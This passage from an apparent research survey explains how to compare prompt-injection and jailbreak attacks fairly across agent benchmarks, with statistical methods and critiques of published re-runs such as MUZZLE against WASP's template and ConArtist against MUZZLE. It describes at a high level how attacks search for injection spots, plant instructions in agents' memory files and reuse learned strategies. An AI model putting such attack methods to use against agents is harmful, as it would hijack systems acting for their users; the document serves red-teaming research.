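An attack paper can run the baseline and the new attack on exactly the same cases, whereas a clinical trial usually gives each patient one treatment and relies on randomization to make its groups similar. To serve as an anchor between two papers, the baseline still has to be the same attack in both, with the same number of tries, and it has to succeed some of the time. The stock attack on InjecAgent never worked against GPT-OSS-20B, so it would be useless as an anchor there, because subtracting zero from the new attack's success rate leaves that rate unchanged.

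The result can also depend on the scale. If one paper's new attack raises the ASR from 10% to 25% and another's raises it from 50% to 70%, the second gain is larger in percentage points, 20 against 15. But the first attack multiplies the odds, the ratio of successes to failures, by 3, and the second multiplies them by only about 2.3. Cochran thought that when proportions varied widely, a difference between two proportions was more likely to stay constant on a scale such as log-odds, and medical researchers often use that scale for the same purpose. Phillippo and colleagues want analysts to use the scale that is standard for the outcome. Attack research has no such convention, so a comparison should at least show whether the ranking is the same in percentage points and in odds.

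Anchoring reduces precision because the errors of the two comparisons add up. *Estimating the Power of Indirect Comparisons* cites a result that an indirect estimate needs four times as many trials as a direct one to be equally precise, if the trials have similar variability and are split evenly between the two comparisons. A small lead in an indirect comparison of two modest benchmarks is therefore weak evidence.

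Phillippo and colleagues point out that adjusting for differences between patients cannot correct for differences in how each trial gave its treatment, since every patient on that treatment received it in that way. Similarly, when each attack paper uses its own judge, reweighting the cases cannot separate the attack's effect from the judge's, because all of attack A's results come from one judge and all of attack B's from the other. Anchoring to a shared baseline helps if a judge's leniency raises the new attack's and the baseline's rates equally, but not if the judge is lenient only toward the kind of output the new attack produces.

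## How to re-run two benchmarks' attacks on the cases they share

In a paired re-evaluation, a team runs both attacks again on the shared cases, against the same target and with the same judge, and compares the results case by case. This removes the differences in target and judge that reweighting cannot correct. The comparison applies only to the shared cases, and it means little unless both attacks were run fairly.

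### Settle the claim and the cases first

The team should first write down the claim it wants to test. For example, it might claim that, against a particular agent and with ten attempts per case, the new attack deletes data or gains access to an account more often than the old one, with every shared cell weighted equally. "The new attack is stronger" is too vague to test. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release.

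A team that hopes to show that two attacks work equally well also has to decide, before seeing the results, how small a gap counts as equal. Otherwise, it could choose a limit just above the gap it found. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which compares a model's behaviour at different times, fixes such limits in advance.

Next, the team lists the shared cells and every case in them before anyone looks at success rates by cell. The list should include cases that suit one of the attacks badly. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots, replaces garbled attack prompts with valid ones from a different attack of the same type. This makes sense for testing models, but in a comparison of attacks it would credit one attack with another's successes. The team should repair a prompt that its own code garbled, but count a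 prompt that the attack garbled as a failure.

### Freeze everything except the attack

The team should run both attacks against the same model version, scaffold, system prompt, sampling settings and defences. For each case, both attacks should also start from the same user request and application state, so the team has to reset the application after every run. Companies can change a hosted model without notice, so it is safer to alternate between the two attacks than to finish one before starting the other.

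The injection point is harder to hold constant because *MUZZLE* selects where to place its text, and it often selected replies to an issue over the issue's description. It is defensible either to fix the injection point, which would remove part of the method and test only the wording, or to leave it free, which would test placement and wording together.

Neither attack should have a hidden advantage on the target model. The MLCommons benchmark never tests a model that was used to create or tune its attacks. A team could follow that rule, or tune both attacks on the target with equal budgets.

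The team also has to choose each attack's settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) reports tests on Mistral-7B of PAIR, a jailbreak in which one model keeps rewriting a request for another. PAIR succeeded on 69% of requests with the best of nine settings and on 39.7% on average. At the greatest depth of rewriting, at least one of PAIR's three templates worked on 88% of the requests. Picking the best setting after seeing results on the shared cases therefore amounts to giving an attack extra attempts. The team can instead choose settings using other cases, or run every setting for both attacks and report all the results.

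Finally, the judge should not know which attack produced a run. The injected text may give the attack away, so the judge should see only the agent's actions and the final state of the application where those are enough. Blinding does not remove errors that depend on an attack's typical output. If an attack's true success rate is α, and the judge accepts a share t of real successes and a share f of failures, then on average

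measured ASR = tα + f(1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two targets have the same true rate, 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The shares t and f can differ between attacks as well as between targets, so people should check a random sample of verdicts from each attack.

### Port each attack and check it at home

Porting an attack means making it work in software its designers did not use. A bad port can be mistaken for a weak attack because both have low success rates. Running the re-implemented attack in its original setting first, and comparing its success rate with the published one, guards against this mistake.

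*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 30 jailbreaks, using language models to write the code from each paper and, where it existed, the official code. The reproduced success rates were on average only 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but this is partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The typical gap was 5.7 points, and individual gaps ran from −16 to +20. The procedure also gave an extra round of repairs to attacks that came out more than 10 points too low, but not to those that came out too high, which pushes the average up. The attack that came out 20 points too high had stronger retries than the original, so it was no longer quite the same attack. A team should decide in advance how large a gap it will accept, and apply that limit to rates that are too high as well as too low.

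Porting an attack from its paper alone, without the official code, can badly understate the attack. Fang and colleagues compared versions of five attacks written from the paper alone with versions written from both the paper and its code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, against 77.0% in the original papers. Using the code raised one attack's rate by 48.6 points. These averages are not typical, because the five included the attacks with the largest gains over their published rates.

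Sometimes the home check fails or is impossible. The MLCommons team could not reproduce some published rates. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) say that almost no adaptive attack, meaning one that changes in response to the target, can be reproduced when a new frontier model comes out. Most papers omit the code or the attacking model for fear of misuse. The original team can instead run its own attack on the frozen cases and send back the logs for blind scoring. If the original target no longer exists, you can at least run the original code and the port on the same available model and compare the results.

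### Run both attacks in both environments

The home check uses the old target and the old cases. The best design, a crossed one, also runs both attacks on the shared cells in both benchmarks' environments, against the new frozen target. Many comparisons use only one environment. For example, *MUZZLE* ran WASP's template in its own environment.

Suppose that both attacks are run on the shared cases in environment A, where attack A was developed. Attack A succeeds in 60% of the cases and attack B in 20%. Attack B may be weak, or porting it to environment A may have broken it. The last two columns show two possible sets of results from environment B.

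| | Environment A | Environment B, first possibility | Environment B, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Attack B | 20% | 15% | 65% |

In the first possibility, B does much worse than A even in B's own environment, so a bad port is an unlikely explanation. In the second, each attack beats the other in its own environment. One or both ports may be faulty, or each attack may depend on features of its own environment, such as where comments appear on a page. The logs can help distinguish these explanations. If the agent never opened the page with the injection, or the application cut the text short, the attack failed because the agent did not receive the full injection.

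Averaging the second pattern would give A 55% and B 42.5%, which describes neither environment. The team should report all four rates. If it cannot run the full design, it should at least run each attack in its original benchmark's environment against the frozen target.

### Match a fixed template with an attack that adapts

A fixed template has one text for each case, while an adaptive attack may try dozens, using the target's responses to improve them. Comparing one attempt with the template to fifty with the adaptive attack mostly measures the effect of extra attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two jailbreaks, and it recommends giving attacks equal numbers of responses.

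For an agent, a fair unit is one complete run of the user's task. If the adaptive attack gets fifty runs, the template should get fifty fresh runs. The attacker's plain instruction, with no attack technique, is worth fifty runs too. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered harmful request to Llama 2 7B fifty times at a high temperature, which makes responses more varied, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% with a slightly different judge.

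Attacks run under the same conditions can still need very different amounts of computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the computation jailbreaks used, including the target's, the attacking model's and the judge's. Against one version of the Tulu 3 model, PAIR succeeded on 75% of requests within ten queries, and an attack that picks randomly among eight fixed templates succeeded on 67%. But the templates needed only 40.9 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate, while PAIR needed 79.9 trillion. PAIR is therefore better than the templates if the target limits the number of queries, but worse if computing power is scarce. For models whose size is secret, the comparison would have to use money or tokens instead of operations.

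Some attacks also use many queries before the first test case. *PISmith* (2026) presents a prompt injection attack trained by reinforcement learning, which used 15,000 queries in training and then 10 per case. TAP, which searches through many rewrites for each case, needed no training but averaged 48.3 queries per case. On *PISmith*'s 1,700 cases, the trained attack used 32,000 queries in total and TAP about 82,000. On an overlap of 40 cases, the trained attack would use 15,400 and TAP only about 1,900. The trained attack uses fewer queries in total only after about 390 cases. A paper should therefore report training and testing queries separately.

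Failed lines of attack also add to the number of queries a re-run needs. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) stored 200 messages for Mistral Large 3 and 1,968 for GPT-OSS-20B, but only from the final successful paths. Including abandoned branches, the experiment made more than 97,000 queries across all its models.

Plotting success against query budget for both attacks is the most informative solution. This needs no extra runs if the log records the query at which the attack first succeeded on each case. Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attacker succeeded on 69% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash within 150 queries and 94% within 320. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the figures were 13% and 34%. If the two attacks' curves cross, the better attack depends on the budget, so the team should state its main budget in advance.

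### Compare the results case by case

Suppose the re-run covers 40 shared cases in one environment, with one result per attack per case.

| | Old attack succeeds | Old attack fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attack succeeds | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| New attack fails | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Total | 14 | 26 | 40 |

The new attack's rate is 22/40, or 55%, and the old one's is 14/40, or 35%. In 28 cases the attacks had the same result, which says nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 12. If the attacks were equally strong, each of these would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The old attack can win 0, 1 or 2 of the 12 in 1, 12 and 66 ways. Doubling the sum, to allow for equally lopsided results the other way, gives

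p = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² = 158 / 4,096 ≈ 0.039.

Pairing also makes the estimate of the gap more precise. A reader who had only the two totals would have to treat them as independent, with a standard error of

√(0.55 × 0.45/40 + 0.35 × 0.65/40) ≈ 10.9 percentage points.

With the paired results, the attacks disagree in 30% of cases and the gap is 20 points, so the standard error is

√((0.30 − 0.20²)/40) ≈ 8.1 percentage points.

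The usual 95% interval for the gap narrows from between −1 and +41 points to between +4 and +36. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains why this happens when two models answer the same questions. If both models tend to get the same questions wrong, the shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The same applies to two attacks that tend to fail on the same cases.

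Miller bases intervals on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results are roughly normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that specialized benchmarks are often too small for this. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For paired comparisons with few questions, every non-Bayesian interval they tried was too narrow, including those from bootstrapping, which resamples the data. Their objection applies to 40 cases, so a simple Bayesian alternative is useful here. It adds one to each of the four counts, which amounts to assuming that all mixes of the four outcomes are equally likely before seeing the data. This gives an interval of roughly +3 to +34 points and a probability of about 99% that the new attack is better on cases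 like these. The conclusion is therefore the same with either method, but it could depend on the method if the attacks' results were closer.

The team can check the whole set-up with a null test, running the old attack twice and analysing the two sets of results as if they came from different attacks. If the two runs differ in 8 of 40 cases, many of the 12 disagreements above may be chance variation between runs.

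### Repeats are not new cases

Agents behave differently from run to run, so the team should run each case several times. Five runs of 40 cases give 200 results per attack, but those results still cover only 40 cases. If every case came out the same way each time, the extra runs would add no information, yet pooling all 200 results would cut the standard error from 8.1 to 3.6 points. The team should instead average the runs within each case and analyse the 40 differences between the attacks. To get a p-value, the team can swap the two attacks' labels at random within each case, repeat this thousands of times, and calculate the share of repeats that give a gap at least as large as the one observed.

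Miller's formula shows what repeats can achieve. With n cases and K runs of each, the variance of an average success rate is

(V + W/K) / n,

where V is the variation between cases and W is the average variation between runs of the same case. If the cases' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two runs reduce the variance by a third and four runs by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because only new cases reduce the part that comes from V. A repeat must also cover the whole attempt budget. If an attack gets ten tries, repeating it means giving it another ten from scratch.

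Some attacks learn from one case to the next, so their results on different cases are not independent. Kurakin and colleagues let their attacker keep a database of successful strategies. Starting from an empty database, it succeeded in 65% of cases against Gemini 3.8 Flash when it could not add strategies during the run and 95% when it could. With a weaker attacking model, the rates were 9% and 39%. The order of the cases may then matter too. The team can clear the attack's memory after each case or, if learning is part of the claim, repeat the whole sequence in several random orders and treat each sequence as one observation.

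### Clusters, and gaps that differ between cells

Cases that share ingredients also depend on each other. WASP reuses each GitLab goal in several cases, so if an agent never deletes a project, the attack fails in every case with that goal. Suppose the 40 cases above came from four cells of ten cases each.

| Cell | Both succeed | Only new | Only old | Neither | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code hosting, delete data | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | +50 |
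| Code hosting, gain access | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | +40 |
| Forum, delete data | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Forum, gain access | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 | −10 |

The new attack's net wins in the four cells are 5, 4, 0 and −1, an average of 2. Miller's clustered standard error adds up the deviations from the average within each cell before squaring them:

√(3² + 2² + (−2)² + (−3)²) / 40 ≈ 12.7 percentage points.

The interval for the 20-point gap now runs from −5 to +45. This is still too narrow, because the formula needs many clusters and there are only four. Whether to use this interval depends on the claim. For a claim about these four cells alone, the 8.1 points are reasonable if the cases within each cell share no further ingredients. For a claim about other applications and intents, the sample is only the four cells. Cells in the same application are also not independent, because a fault in the port to the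 forum would affect both forum cells. Clustering by application would leave two clusters, which is far too few for a standard error.

To find out whether the gap in the table differs between applications, it is better to test the difference between the gaps than to test each cell separately and compare the p-values. The new attack leads by 45 points on the code-hosting site and trails by 5 on the forum, a difference of 50 points. Shuffling the application labels among the 40 cases produces a difference that large in either direction only about 0.4% of the time. When the four cells are tested separately, none has a p-value below 0.05, and the most lopsided, 5 to 0, gives 0.063.

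That is good evidence that these particular sets of cases differ, but weak evidence about code hosting and forums in general. Shuffling whole cells instead of cases allows only six arrangements, so the p-value could not fall below one in three.

With many cells and few cases in each, a hierarchical model can help. It estimates an average gap and how much the gap varies from cell to cell:

log-odds of success = cell's difficulty + case's difficulty + (average gap + cell's deviation, if the attack is the new one).

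The model pulls extreme results in small cells toward the average, so if the new attack won all three cases in a cell, its estimated win rate there would be below 100%. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. With twenty shared cells, such a model could estimate the variation between cells fairly well. With four, the answer would depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions, so reporting the raw table is more honest.

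### How much a small overlap can support

The exact McNemar test needs at least six cases where only one attack succeeds to reach p < 0.05, even if the same attack succeeds in all of them. Kurakin and colleagues compared their attack with an open-source one on 80 AgentDojo cases; theirs succeeded on 6 and the other on 2. The p-value would be 0.125 if the 2 were among the 6, and 0.29 if neither was. The difference is therefore not significant whatever the overlap, even though one success rate is three times the other.

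Miller's formula for planning an experiment gives the number of cases needed to detect a true gap of size δ four times out of five, at the usual 5% level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²,

where v is the variance of the case-by-case differences. If the attacks disagree in 30% of cases, v is 0.30 − δ². Forty cases can then reliably detect only a gap of about 22 points or more, and detecting a 10-point gap takes about 230 cases. Forty cases cannot show that two attacks are equally good to within 10 points either. Even if the measured gap were exactly zero, the 95% interval would extend about 17 points each way. All these figures assume independent cases, so clustering makes them worse.

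*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, which makes results look more certain than they are. When two benchmarks share few cells, adding shared cells will often help more than adding runs. A team can do this by building the missing intents in one of the environments.

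### What to publish

A paired analysis needs at least four counts per cell: the cases where both attacks succeeded, where only the new one did, where only the old one did, and where neither did. A table with one row per run is much better, because later researchers can match it with their own results on the same cases and software can analyse it directly. For example, *evalci* (2026), a Python library, computes intervals and significance tests from per-item results. A team that withholds attack text for safety can still publish the table by using code numbers to identify attacks and cases.

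| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | Main comparison, budget, cell weights, exclusion rules, and the date the team fixed them |
| Cell map | Application, intent and required end state for each case, with any disputed matches |
| Each run | Case, user task, attacker goal, injection point, environment, attack, settings, repeat number and order |
| Outcome | Whether the agent read the injection, the judge's verdict, any human verdict, and the reason for any invalid run |
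| Effort | Query of first success, total queries including abandoned branches, cost, and training queries listed separately |
| Target | Exact model version, scaffold version, settings, defences and dates of the runs |
| Port | Published rate, rate in the home check, number of cases, and every change to the attack |
| Judge | Version, instructions, and error rates for each attack |

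## Published re-evaluations on shared cases

Syros, Rose and colleagues, who built *MUZZLE*, tested its attack texts against the fixed template that the older WASP attack wraps around its attacker goals, using the same goals and simulated websites for both. MUZZLE's texts fully achieved the attacker's goal in 86.7% of runs, compared with 20% for WASP's template. A different mix of cases cannot explain the gap, because both attacks ran on the same ones. But the way the team chose those cases, and the texts to run on them, probably explains part of it.

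### MUZZLE against WASP's template

MUZZLE searches for an attack by recording how an agent carries out a user's task, picking a spot on the visited pages where an ordinary user could write, and drafting, testing and revising text to place there. The search ends when the agent completes the attacker's goal or no promising spots are left. Syros and colleagues ran these searches in The Zoo, a simulated web that includes the code-hosting site Gitea, the forum Postmill and a marketplace called Classifieds. They selected "representative adversarial objectives with confirmed end-to-end attacks" for the comparison with WASP and ran each attack ten times per application.

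| | Gitea | Postmill | Classifieds | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASP's template | 10% | 0% | 50% | 20% |
| MUZZLE's texts | 90% | 90% | 80% | 86.7% |

They give two main reasons to believe the gap is real. WASP fixes the place of injection in advance, while MUZZLE looks for the most effective one. WASP's attacks are also mostly single attempts that divert the agent without getting it to finish the attacker's task. WASP's results support the second reason, since its attacks diverted agents far more often than they achieved the attacker's goal. Evtimov and colleagues called for stronger attacks that control an agent more consistently.

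Syros and colleagues ran a small experiment to separate the effect of the attack text from that of its placement. For the goal of adding a collaborator on Gitea, they put different texts in the spot MUZZLE had chosen and ran each five times without revisions. MUZZLE's text fully succeeded twice, while WASP's template and a bare instruction never diverted the agent. The difference between two successes in five and none in five could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.44), but it is in the same direction as the main comparison. When they put the texts in the issue's title instead, every text exceeded the field's character limit and failed, so those runs don't measure how persuasive the texts were.

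Syros and colleagues caution that a direct comparison is otherwise "hindered by differences in environment and objectives". Classifieds, for instance, has no counterpart in WASP. On the other two applications, the template succeeded in 1 of 20 runs and MUZZLE's texts in 18 of 20. Excluding Classifieds therefore widens the gap in success rates from 67 to 85 percentage points.

Even those two applications don't strictly provide a shared cell. One benchmark uses Gitea and the other uses GitLab. Both use Postmill, but Syros and colleagues list all three of their Postmill goals (deleting the account, posting a scam link and stealing credentials) as unexplored in WASP. The re-run therefore shows how WASP's template does on MUZZLE's goals, but it can't be used to infer how MUZZLE would do on WASP's 84 cases.

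The template was also running outside the environment its designers wrote it for. Syros and colleagues do not state which model this comparison targeted or where on the page they placed the template. Still, its low score is not clear evidence that it was ported badly. In WASP's own runs with o1, 16.7% of attacks fully succeeded. If the true rate were the same in The Zoo, 20 runs would produce one success or none about 13% of the time. This check is rough because the target models may differ. The template also succeeded five times on Classifieds, which shows that it can work there.

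The check depends on comparing published rates that count the same kind of success. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), which presents another attack on web agents, cites WASP as showing "attack success rates between 16% and 86%". The upper figure is WASP's partial success rate, so it isn't comparable with MUZZLE's 86.7%, which counts only full successes.

### What the 86.7% measures

*MUZZLE* also reports how often its searches succeeded. It ran five searches for each of three goals per application, with GPT-4o as the target in a scaffold called BrowserUse.

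| Application | Searches | Agent adopted the attacker's goal | Agent completed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitea | 15 | 11 | 3 |
| Postmill | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| Classifieds | 15 | 11 | 5 |
| Total | 45 | 34 (76%) | 15 (33%) |

Across all models and scaffolds, and including attacks that crossed from one application to another, 44 of 100 searches fully succeeded. These are the 44 new attacks announced in the paper.

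A system that succeeds in 33% of its searches can score 86.7% in a comparison if the team replays texts that have already worked. Replaying is the most natural reading of "confirmed end-to-end attacks". It would also explain why MUZZLE scored 90% on Gitea in the comparison with WASP, even though the most successful Gitea goal in the table above produced an attack in only two of five searches. The 86.7% therefore measures how reliably a successful attack works again, while the 33% measures the chance that a search finds one.

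This kind of selection can make two equally good attacks score very differently. Suppose each attack's search has a one-in-three chance of producing a text that works 90% of the time, and otherwise produces a text that never works. If a team runs a fresh search for every case, both attacks succeed in 30% of runs. If the team runs only confirmed texts for the first attack but unscreened texts for the second, the first scores 90% and the second 30%.

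Choosing the goals by success probably mattered less than choosing the texts. Eight of the nine goals in the table had at least one full success, so the rule excluded only the goal of adding a webhook to eavesdrop on a Gitea repository. But the team could still choose among the eight, whose success rates ranged from one in five searches to four in five.

An attacker who searches once and uses whatever text results would succeed about 29% of the time (the 33% search rate × the 86.7% replay rate), assuming that texts from failed searches never work. The same calculation gives 18% on Gitea, 42% on Postmill and 27% on Classifieds, compared with 10%, 0% and 50% for WASP's template. MUZZLE would still do better on Gitea and Postmill, but worse on Classifieds. These estimates are crude because the search rates cover all three goals per application, while the template's rates cover only the selected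 goals.

Which number is relevant depends on the attacker. The 86.7% is relevant to one who can rehearse on a copy of the agent and use only the texts that worked. For that attacker, a fair comparison would also try several placements and wordings of WASP's template and keep the best. MUZZLE also had more information, since during a search it reads the traffic between a local copy of the agent and its language model. It had more tries as well, with 9 of its 15 successes coming on the first test of a text against the agent and 6 only after the system had revised its approach.

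The ten runs per application also seem to repeat a single goal. For these three goals, MUZZLE's 9 successes against 1 on Gitea would be very unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.001, Fisher's exact test), and its lead on Postmill is even wider. The difference of 8 successes against 5 on Classifieds could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.35).

The result still shows that, for some goals on Gitea and Postmill, MUZZLE found texts that work nearly every time, while WASP's template almost never works. This is a serious finding about those agents. But the difference between 86.7% and 20% is a poor estimate of how much better MUZZLE would do on goals that someone else had chosen.

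### ConArtist's re-run of MUZZLE

Rong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conartist*, later compared MUZZLE with their own newer system, ConArtist, which also adapts its attacks to the agent's behaviour. Most of their cases come from ClawBench, a benchmark they built around OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that operates a user's computer. ClawBench has 576 cases in 11 scenarios, such as email, databases and web browsing. They also used 24 cases set on a Reddit-style forum from RedTeamCUA, another team's benchmark. Every method had at most three attempts per case, and all methods used the same attacking model on ClawBench.

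| Target model | Cases | MUZZLE | ConArtist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 576, ClawBench | 17.7% | 32.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 576, ClawBench | 11.3% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 576, ClawBench | 7.1% | 21.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 576, ClawBench | 5.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 24, forum | 37.5% | 66.7% |

On ClawBench, MUZZLE did better than the three other baselines but worse than ConArtist against each of the four models. Across the 44 combinations of scenario and model, ConArtist led in 39, MUZZLE led in 3, and the two tied in 2.

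The 33% from MUZZLE's original searches is a fairer comparison for these results than its 86.7%, because Rong and colleagues counted every case, including those where MUZZLE never found a working attack. Its 37.5% on the forum is close to its original search rate. Its lower rates on ClawBench could be due to newer target models, different goals, a limit of three attempts, a different attacking model, or a port that lost part of the method.

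Rong and colleagues ported MUZZLE, which was designed for web agents, to OpenClaw, which mostly works by calling tools. They replaced the parts that depended on MUZZLE's original environment, including those that plant the text and judge success. They kept the main search procedure, but they don't report running their version in the original environment to check whether it reproduces the published rates.

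The web-browsing results show why that check would help. MUZZLE failed in all 224 tests (56 cases with each of four models), even though it was built for browsing. The scenario may just be hard, as ConArtist succeeded in only 21 of the same tests and in none against GPT-5.4. In about 63% of MUZZLE's failed cases, the logs show signs that the agent checked the injected instructions, their risks or the trustworthiness of the information, so the text had probably reached it. Faults in the port could have caused some of the remaining failures.

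ConArtist's lead also depends partly on the number of attempts. Against Qwen3.5-Plus on ClawBench, ConArtist succeeded in 15.6% of cases on the first attempt, slightly below the 17.7% that MUZZLE reached after three. On the forum, ConArtist succeeded in 54.2% of cases on the first attempt, well above MUZZLE's 37.5% after three.

The forum cases are the best part of the design because neither team wrote them. ConArtist's success rate there was about 1.8 times MUZZLE's, almost the same ratio as on ClawBench with the same target. This is evidence that ConArtist's lead doesn't come only from its designers having written the test. However, the sample is small, with ConArtist succeeding in 16 of the 24 cases and MUZZLE in 9. Rong and colleagues report only these totals, so the p-value from McNemar's test could range from about 0.016, if ConArtist succeeded wherever MUZZLE did, to about 0.21, if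 their successes overlapped as little as possible. The 24 cases also reuse 12 goals, so they are not fully independent.

Rong and colleagues also tested whether ConArtist's stored strategies worked on tasks the attacker had not seen. Without access to the agent's internal record, the strategies succeeded in 3.7% of cases when the researchers altered the user's task and in 2.8% when they assigned tasks at random. MUZZLE's 86.7% comes from the much easier situation in which the attacker already knows the task, and an attack that is highly reliable when repeated on one case may rarely work on another.

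### Moving the attacks or the models to another benchmark

A team can also keep its attacks and change the test cases. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, studied agents that review their own plans for safety, and asked whether they stop when the review finds a problem. After testing attacks on a set of 50 tasks, Wang repeated the experiment on a larger set of 200 and on 27 tasks from AgentDojo. These are the success rates when the agent could ignore its own warnings:

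| Target model | Wang's 50 tasks | Wang's 200 tasks | 27 AgentDojo tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 38.7% | 48.1% | 50.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.7% | 43.7% | 43.7% |
| Grok-4 | 26.4% | 83.0% | 76.8% |

The attacks' success rate against GPT-5.5 was 12 points higher on AgentDojo's tasks than on Wang's original 50. This makes it unlikely that they worked only because Wang had written convenient cases. The increase was much larger for Grok-4, which had the lowest attack success rate of the three models on the original tasks and the highest on AgentDojo's.

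That reversal does not seem peculiar to AgentDojo, because Grok-4 was also the most vulnerable model on Wang's own larger set, shown in the middle column. For all three models, the results on those 200 tasks are close to the results on AgentDojo, while the results on the original 50 tasks differ from both. A second set of cases from the same source can help show whether a difference in results comes from the benchmarks or from small samples of tasks.

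A defence that works on one benchmark can also fail on another. When Wang made the agents stop at any warning, attacks on Grok-4 succeeded in 0.9% of runs on the original 50 tasks but 47.3% on AgentDojo's. Wang attributes the difference to Grok-4's safety verdicts, which often contained no warning that the software could recognize. With this defence, attacks on the other two models succeeded in 0% of runs on the original tasks and 2.5% on AgentDojo's.

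These results can't be used to rank Wang's attacks against AgentDojo's own, because Wang did not re-run AgentDojo's attacks. The attacker's access also differs, since AgentDojo's attacker can only plant text in content that the agent reads, while most of Wang's attacks write directly into the agent's plan. Wang's version of the attack through tool outputs succeeded only 1.8% of the time on the original tasks. The 50.7% rate is therefore not comparable with published rates for indirect prompt injection on AgentDojo, even though the attacker goals come from the same benchmark.

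Another design keeps only the models the same. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes attack cases and the files and web pages they need. The researchers used its output to build RedClaw-Bench, which has 330 cases. They compared one part of this benchmark with three existing benchmarks on the same two models. In that part, the attacker tries to plant instructions in files that the agent will load again in later sessions, such as its memory.

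| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| AgentDyn | at most 1% | at most 1% |
| DTap | 40.0% | 25.2% |
| RedClaw-Bench (planting instructions) | 64.7% | 62.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that AgentDojo and AgentDyn are outdated for testing the latest assistants. The first author also led the work on AgentDyn, so this conclusion is not simply self-promotion. But the four benchmarks differ in their goals, applications and attacks, so readers cannot tell from the table which of these differences produced the higher rates. Wang's runs suggest that AgentDojo's goals are not too hard in themselves, since an attacker with access to the agent's plan achieved them about half the time against GPT-5.5.

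For RedClaw-Bench, Li and colleagues also kept a case only if the attack worked in a trial run against OpenClaw with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After they had generated 1,500 samples, 20.1% of the cases about planting instructions and 46.1% of those that start with the instructions already planted had passed. On the finished benchmark, attacks against the same model succeeded in 81.3% and 90.7% of cases, respectively. The team also rejected cases with technical faults, so the pass rates are not attack success rates. Even so, the filter must have raised this model's success rate, and it probably raised other models' rates too, since an attack that works on one model is more likely to work on another.

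In these results, attacks that had worked once on DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked again in 81% to 91% of cases, so MUZZLE's 86.7% is roughly the rate one would expect from replaying known successes.

Success rates also depend on the type of attack. RedClaw-Bench includes 30 ordinary indirect prompt injections, which are closer to what AgentDojo tests. These succeeded in 23.3% of cases against OpenAI's coding agent Codex and 16.7% against Anthropic's Claude Code. The attacks that plant instructions succeeded in 65.0% of cases against Codex and 26.7% against Claude Code, so much of the high rate for Codex comes from attacks that AgentDojo doesn't include. The ordinary injections still succeeded more often than the 1% on AgentDojo, but the scaffolds differed and the cases had again been selected because they succeeded in a trial run.

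### When the newcomer runs the test

The older attack lost overall in *MUZZLE*, in *Conartist*, and in Kurakin and colleagues' comparison of their attack with an open-source one on 80 AgentDojo cases. Three comparisons are too few to establish that re-run baselines usually lose. If they do, it may simply be because people publish new attacks that improve on old ones. But a team also knows its own method best, has more reason to fix that method's faults, and may never publish a comparison it loses.

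A new attack's win is therefore weak evidence that it is better. Suppose that a better attack wins 95% of published comparisons, and that an attack which is no better wins 80% because teams rarely publish their losses. A win then multiplies the odds that the new attack is better by only 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. The details of a comparison can be much more informative, such as a win on another team's cases or a baseline that first reproduces its published rate.

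An independent re-run would add most where the original team had choices to make. For MUZZLE and WASP, an outside team could choose goals from both benchmarks before running either attack, start a fresh search for every case, and count failed searches as failures. It could also use the crossed design, running both attacks in WASP's environment and in The Zoo. An outside team could still port an attack badly, so it should ask each attack's designers to check the port.

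A representative successful search on Postmill took MUZZLE about 15 minutes. At that pace, one search for each of WASP's 42 pairings of a user task with an attacker goal would take only about 10 hours, though failed searches may take longer. Getting enough cases would be harder. If MUZZLE kept its search rate of 33% and WASP's template kept its 16.7%, the true gap would be about 17 points. An 80% chance of detecting that gap would require about 77 independent cases if the two attacks had different outcomes on 30% of them, so the team would have to add new goals or user tasks to WASP's.

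## Experiments that change the attacker's goal, the application or the place of injection

Re-running two attacks fairly on the cells they share does not show what would happen in the other cells. Several studies help with this by testing the same models while changing the attacker's goal, the application or the place of injection.

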